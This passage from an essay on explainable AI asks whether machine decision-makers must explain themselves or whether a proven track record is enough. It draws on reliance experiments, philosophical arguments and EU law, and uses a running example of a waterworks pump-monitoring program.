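**Stated confidence** belongs to the second group. Suppose the program marks half its recommendations "90% sure" and half "60% sure", and both figures are accurate. If Ana, working alone, judges 70% of the pumps in each half correctly, she should follow the program on the first half and her own judgement on the second. She would then be right 80% of the time, rather than the 75% she would get by always following the program. But if the pumps that are hard for the program are equally hard for her, she will judge only 60% of the second half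 correctly and gain nothing by relying on her own judgement there.

She also can't tell from the confidence figure which of the "90% sure" recommendations are wrong. Palod and colleagues say this explains why, in a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the machine's real reliability without making their decisions more accurate. Language models also often overstate their confidence, particularly on specialised questions.

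**A displayed track record** shows Ana how often the program is right overall, so she can judge whether it generally does better than she does. Mishra's participants might have gained more from believing that the advice was right 75% of the time than from any explanation. But the figure is the same for every pump, so it can't help Ana pick out the program's mistakes. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased reliance, and others in which conveying uncertainty reduced it. Neither change is an improvement unless people were relying on the system too little or too much before. None of the three recent experiments compared a track record with an explanation.

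Participants in Kim's experiment did best with sources alone. Compared with no support, sources raised acceptance of Theta's right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of its wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Since half of Theta's answers were right, participants answered correctly about 45% of the time with no support, 48% with an explanation, 53% with sources and 52% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers again, to 77%.

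When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question, so part of the benefit may come from the extra time. At the waterworks, the equivalent of a source would be a link to the raw sensor readings or the relevant page of the manual.

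Seeing arguments for and against a machine's answer may also encourage people to think for themselves. In Palod's experiment, people shown both were more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though the second change was small enough to be chance. Ben could help Ana in the same way by telling her the best reason to leave the pump running.

### What people assess

People do seem to use explanations when deciding whether to rely on a machine. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine treated its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers. Three, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea. In the main experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no explanation, and 19 wrote that they had done so when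 it contradicted itself.

But their assessments were not very accurate. Palod's participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published figures imply that they found the chain of thought helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. For explanations that defended the answer, the figures were about 84% and 82%, so finding one helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. In the made-up example of Ana and Ben, a good explanation had a ratio of 4, and even a single right decision had a ratio of 1.5.

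Participants rated these one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model wrote them afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached that answer.

Explanations may also discourage the questions that would tell people more. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. Ana learns most about Ben's beliefs by asking what he would do in other cases, but she wouldn't ask the program such questions if its first answer satisfied her.

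These experiments mostly show people judging one answer at a time, rather than working out what rules the machine follows and using them to decide how far to rely on it next time, as Ana does with Ben's explanations. Hong and Roth tested something closer to that by asking people to predict GPT-4's next answers, and explanations improved accuracy by only two percentage points. Users therefore assess machines through explanations only in a limited sense, mostly by judging whether an answer sounds right. Ana can still use the button to find out what to measure. If she uses it to decide how far to trust the program, she will probably become more confident without becoming much better at spotting its mistakes.

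## Must a machine decision-maker explain itself, or is proven reliability enough?

If the "Why?" button won't help Ana spot the program's mistakes, the company could replace it with the program's test results. Suppose that in trials at other waterworks, the program recommended stopping 100 pumps, and 90 of them were failing. Ana depended on Ben's explanations mainly because he had no track record when he arrived. These trials would give the program one, so perhaps she doesn't need to ask it anything.

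### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic program is accurate than about whether anyone can explain its results. In medicine, people often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

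Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than theory, and that choosing a less accurate program because we can understand it may harm patients.

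Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to comparing a diagnostic program to lithium. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can say why she prescribes it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. The program takes over some of her judgement, and we normally expect people to give reasons for their judgements. But the doctor's reason is also a track record. Ana could likewise say that she is stopping pump 7 because the program has been right about 90 pumps out of 100. That would be a respectable reason, but it would be the same for every pump the program recommends stopping.

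Durán and Jongsma defend a more general version of London's view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They build on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say what makes the process reliable. Under their version, *computational reliabilism*, a doctor can justifiably trust a program's recommended chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable.

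Their idea of reliability covers more than a high test score. Their *reliability indicators* include mathematical checks on the program, measures of its performance, the competence of the experts involved and the research practices behind it. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) gives the example of a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate whether someone is a criminal.

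Experts can apply that indicator to the face program because they know its only input is faces. The monitoring program reads sensors and maintenance records, and an engineer can't judge whether it relies on sensible signs of failure without knowing which signs it uses. So even on this theory, somebody may need a partial explanation of the program, though Ana may not need one for each recommendation.

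Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can make an opaque system transparent. They argue that a second program meant to show how the first one works would need an explanation too, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that we can check some explanations directly. If, according to an explanation, the program would have left pump 7 running at 85 degrees, Ana can change the reading to 85 and run the program again.

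Maya Krishnan (2020), whose argument Buijsman also discusses, asks what people want explanations for and suggests that other methods would often do as well. If they want to justify believing the program, its reliability is enough. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare its results for different groups and look for bias in its training data. If they want to combine the program's opinion with a person's, it helps to know which signs each used. For example, if Ana listened to pump 7 and the program measured its temperature, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had measured its temperature.

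The last suggestion works less well when Ana and the program disagree. Suppose both used the temperature, but only the program recommends stopping the pump. As Buijsman points out, knowing that they used the same evidence doesn't show which of them interpreted it correctly. If Ana disagreed with Ben, she would ask him to defend his interpretation.

### When the future differs from the tests

A track record is a good guide only if future cases resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect whether the program is right. Suppose, as before, that the program recommends stopping any pump with a hot bearing and a recently opened casing. In the trials, engineers opened a casing only when a pump sounded wrong, so 90 of the 100 pumps that met both conditions were failing.

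Suppose Ana's waterworks starts regreasing every pump once a year, which makes the bearings run hot for a few days. The next year, the program picks out 100 suspicious pumps as before, 90 of which are failing, but it also picks out 400 freshly greased pumps, of which 5 are failing. Only 95 of its 500 recommendations (19%) are right, although nobody has changed the program.

Krishnan would probably suggest statistical methods that detect unusual cases. They might not help here, because hot bearings and opened casings were common among the pumps in the trials. Engineers now open casings for a different reason, but the readings still look familiar. If Ana had known the program's rule, she could have predicted the problem before the first shutdown.

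A defender of reliability can reply that she should keep recording how the recommendations turn out. If the program flagged a dozen healthy pumps in a row, she would notice that something had changed, whether or not she understood it. This is good advice when mistakes do little harm and are soon discovered. It helps less if a change makes the program overlook failing pumps, since she might find out only when one of them bursts.

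Even if nothing changes, an average can hide a weakness. Suppose 4% of the pumps are of a rare type, and the program is right on only half of those but on 99% of the others. It will still be right 97% of the time overall. Rare mistakes are also hard to rule out by testing. If a program makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100 decisions, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without one (0.99³⁰⁰).

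Using a program can change the cases it is applied to. London discusses a neural network that Rich Caruana and colleagues found to be more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The prediction was right as long as hospitals kept giving them that extra care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent asthmatic patients home.

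It seems right to say that the network was reliable at predicting deaths but that nobody had shown it to be reliable at choosing who needs care. If so, people have to prove reliability separately for each use. But someone still has to notice that the two uses differ, and in this case the clue was the odd result for asthma.

### Who is asking?

Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that debates about explanation often go wrong because people assume that only one kind of person needs one. People who use a program to make decisions need explanations so they can decide for themselves when to accept its advice. The people it makes decisions about need them to have good grounds for trusting it. Regulators may also demand explanations on the public's behalf.

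Cheon treats explanation as a duty that other duties can outweigh, such as accuracy in a medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency. Cheon also sees no need to explain a technology if people have good grounds to trust it and know when to use it, as with a well-tested pill. The greasing example shows how the program could fail the second condition. The trials gave Ana good grounds to trust it, but she didn't know when to stop relying on it.

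### Accurate programs and worse decisions

Ana collaborates with the program on decisions. Buijsman argues that people who care only about results should therefore look at how good the joint decisions are, since these can be much better or worse than the program's own.

Suppose a program makes the right recommendation for 75% of pumps. Ana doesn't fully trust it, so she checks every recommendation, catches 60% of its mistakes and never overrules it when it is right. Together they are right 90% of the time (75 + 0.6 × 25). The waterworks then buys a program that is right for 85% of pumps. Ana relaxes and checks only one recommendation in five. Together they are now right about 87% of the time (85 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 15), so the better program has led to worse decisions.

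Buijsman describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from a program. Recruiters whose program was right 85% of the time did worse, spent less time on the task and clicked less than those whose program was right 75% of the time.

Carelessness may be only part of the explanation. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker program but worse with the stronger one. They were also generally more likely to think for themselves, which can lead people to overrule advice they should have taken when the program is good enough.

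Buijsman also cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The program that helped them was 86% accurate, but Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without its help and 53.9% with it. He attributes this to stubbornness, because people kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the program.

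Stubbornness would explain why the advice didn't help much, but not why accuracy fell. On yes-or-no questions like these, the disagreements in which the program is right must outnumber those in which the person is right by 30.5% of all the reviews (86 − 55.5). If people had switched in 28% of disagreements, equally often when the program was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would have risen by about 8.5 points, to 64%. Either they switched at the wrong times or the program did worse on the reviews they saw, unless the two figures aren't directly comparable.

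In another study he cites, 758 consultants solved problems with or without GPT-4. On business problems where the model lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave 23% worse answers. A short training session on using the model made their answers even worse. But GPT-4 was bad at those problems, so the study shows only that relying on an inaccurate program is dangerous.

Buijsman has some evidence that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good joint decisions, but less that explanations would solve the problem. He accepts that listing the factors that influenced a program's output has made little or no difference in experiments, and suggests this is because such lists don't give people any real understanding of the program. He puts more weight on a 2024 study by Spatola, in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only the chatbot's answers kept relying on it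 after the answers got worse, while explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

He also argues that giving and checking explanations takes effort, so people probably wouldn't have made a habit of it for important decisions if it didn't help. That is plausible for explanations between people, but it gives us less reason to expect a machine's explanations to help, because in experiments they have done little to help people reject wrong advice. If Ana's problem is that she has stopped paying attention, the waterworks could also ask her to write down her own judgement first, or occasionally show her a pump with a known fault and see whether she notices.

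### What a decision subject can do with a reason

A track record is least useful to the people a decision affects. If a family on a hill complains that their shower only trickles and is told that the program responsible is right 90% of the time, they still don't know whether it was wrong in their case.

Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to explanations from institutions they can't easily leave, and she bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Buijsman describes her idea, people need to know how a system works so that they can plan around it, and how it reached a decision so that they can get mistakes corrected. If the family know that the waterworks stops pumps after a service, they can fill the bath the night before. If they know that the program ignores who lives on each street, they can point out that a neighbour uses a dialysis machine at home.

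People may dispute a decision even when they accept all the facts behind it. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses an applicant a loan, and she agrees that its figures for her income and debts are correct. She may still think it gave too much weight to a debt she has nearly repaid. Buijsman argues that data and performance figures aren't enough for this kind of objection, because the applicant needs to know how the system reasoned.

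He has also proposed a more modest kind of openness, as have Loi and colleagues. Institutions could publish what a system is for, how they measure its success, how accurate and biased it is, and how people can complain. This would let the applicant argue that the bank shouldn't use the system at all, without anyone explaining its inner workings. But it wouldn't help her show that a generally good system had made a mistake in her case.

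These arguments still depend largely on results, since people usually want to plan and complain in order to get better results. Other arguments don't depend on results. Buijsman quotes the philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think a fair trial must let defendants put their case even when this isn't necessary to reach the right verdict. Similarly, people might be owed *due consideration*, meaning that whoever decides about them should take the relevant facts of their case seriously. An accurate program might not do this. If it refused a woman a loan only because most people with her postcode default, it might well be right about her, but it would have ignored nearly everything she had done with her money.

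Explaining a decision is different from giving a case due consideration. A bank manager could read an application carefully and explain his decision badly, or ignore the application and make up a good reason afterwards. But if nobody can find out what information a program used, nobody can assure the applicant that her case was properly considered.

The EU has turned some of this into law. Scholars have argued over whether its General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data, contains a right to explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can ask for an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that an automated system actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an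 explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It exempts safety components in the water supply, and the monitoring program might count as one.

### What an overseer needs

Track records are more useful to an inspector who oversees the waterworks than to Ana or the family. She can see thousands of decisions and work out how often the program was wrong, on which pumps, and who was harmed. As Krishnan suggests, she can look for discrimination in the results without knowing how the program produced them.

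She also has to keep mistakes from happening again, which is harder without an explanation. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The likely cause is easy to guess, since both are round and roughly the same colour. Most mistakes are subtler, and if nobody knows what caused one, nobody can be sure that retraining the program has removed the cause. Buijsman admits that even a good explanation may not make the mistake easy to fix, because changing one part of a neural network can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

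### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that we can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. They rely on the difference between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their view, explanation programs such as LIME are meant to provide something like a motivating reason, but they only roughly imitate the model. People can still find normative reasons for the model's decisions.

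They compare this to an appeals court. In the United States, a judge hearing an appeal asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion support the ruling. She doesn't usually try to discover the trial judge's real motives, which may include sympathy for the police.

Their main example is a model that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. Tom is low on the list and wants to know why. The hospital could justify his position by comparing him with other patients on need, chance of surviving the operation and the years of life each would probably gain. It should also be able to say that his race played no part.

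Babic and colleagues then imagine a list that would be very hard to justify. Fifty patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 are black, in their twenties and in good health. The model puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is black, is 57th. Someone might defend even this list if a series of coin tosses had produced it, because the procedure would have treated everyone alike. Babic and colleagues don't say how to weigh fair procedures against fair results, but they suspect that the answer varies by field.

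They don't think every decision needs a justification. Nobody expects one for each trade that a financial program makes, but patients competing for scarce organs might have a right to one. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal to a court. Having to justify decisions makes powerful institutions give reasons that others can challenge, gives everyone a chance to stop and think, and shows respect for the person who loses out.

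This account fits Tom's needs well, but Ana's less well. Babic and colleagues suggest that we ask about machines' motives out of habit, because we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future. Machines, they say, "are only useful or not useful". But Ana doesn't need to suppose that the program has motives. She wants to know its rule about opened casings so that she can predict when the program will stop being useful.

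One of their own examples supports her. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly except that it slightly reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this program would make us trust it less, so they conclude that understanding doesn't always produce trust. But we would be right to trust it less. Someone who could see only the list of patients would find the bias only by counting red sports cars, and probably nobody would think to do that.

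### Checking the result instead

We can sometimes check whether a machine is right instead of asking for an explanation or a justification. Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that in such cases an explanation has no further ethical value. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy. Once she has the result, it hardly matters that the program relied on a feature of the mole's edge. The explanation may still interest researchers, who could test whether that kind of edge is an early sign of cancer.

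We can't check every output in this way. If the candidate a program picks for a job does well, another might still have done better. People also disagree about what makes a candidate good, so they have to judge the considerations behind the choice. An explanation seems most useful here, but Robbins thinks explanation programs can't provide it. He compares using such a program to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees speak to each other. He would avoid opaque models altogether for decisions we really need to understand.

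Robbins is too quick to set aside explanations of results that we can check. Doctors take biopsies of moles that the program classifies as cancerous, but they would normally leave the others alone, so nobody would discover the cancers it missed until later. Similarly, Ana can open a pump that the program flags for shutdown, but she won't open every pump it doesn't flag. An explanation might help her decide which of those to check.

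He is also too pessimistic about testing explanations. We can catch some wrong ones by changing the program's inputs, as Ana can with the bearing temperature. That puts us in a better position than the people he compares us to, who can't judge a translation because they don't know the original language.

In an earlier paper, Robbins gave another argument against requiring explanations. An explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and he thought such a person could write them into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies that we can tell whether someone drives well, and for the right reasons, without being able to write down rules for driving. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about law schools. We might agree that only grades and test scores should count, and still need machine learning to find out how much weight to give each. Ana likewise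 knows which signs of failure are reasonable, but writing a program that combines them well is much harder.

### Explaining the decision and not the program

Buijsman proposes giving opaque programs a different job. He thinks a person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the program. The program can still help, as long as it doesn't simply propose an answer for the person to approve. He gives three examples.

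- **Sepsis.** A program suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand.
- **Breast cancer screening.** Two radiologists normally look at each scan. In a Swedish study, a program replaced one of them, and a woman went for further tests if either the program or the remaining radiologist flagged her scan. This saved work and found more cancers.
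- **Insurance claims.** A program pays straightforward claims automatically. It passes the rest to an employee, who decides without its help and can explain any refusal.

At the waterworks, the program could flag pumps for Ana to inspect, without recommending a shutdown. If she finds a worn bearing, she can give the family and her supervisor an ordinary reason for stopping the pump. She also has to inspect the pumps herself, so she can't just click "approve".

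This arrangement leaves some decisions unexplained. Ana can say why she stopped pump 7, but perhaps not why nobody inspected pump 4 before it burst. A patient whose sepsis the doctors missed might ask why the program never suggested the right test. The problem doesn't arise in Buijsman's insurance example because people rarely complain when an insurer pays them, but few decisions have an outcome that everyone affected is happy with.

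It could also be expensive. Suppose the program again picks out 100 pumps, of which 90 are failing, but Ana can find the fault in only 60 of those. If she stops only those 60, 30 failing pumps keep running. If a seized pump costs 4 and a needless shutdown costs 1, she loses 120, whereas she would have lost only 10 by stopping all 100. Even without counting the time her inspections take, requiring her to find each fault herself would save money only if she missed no more than two of the 90.

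Buijsman accepts that if an opaque program leads to better decisions, the argument from results gives us no reason to reject it. For decisions about loans or kidneys, what we owe the people affected might still count against using it. That objection is weaker when the decision is about a pump and the family lose some water pressure for a day. Ana could then stop the pump even if she found nothing wrong with it, and truthfully tell the family that a program with a good record on similar pumps had advised stopping it. She would have to withdraw that explanation if the waterworks changed how it services its pumps and nobody had tested the program since.
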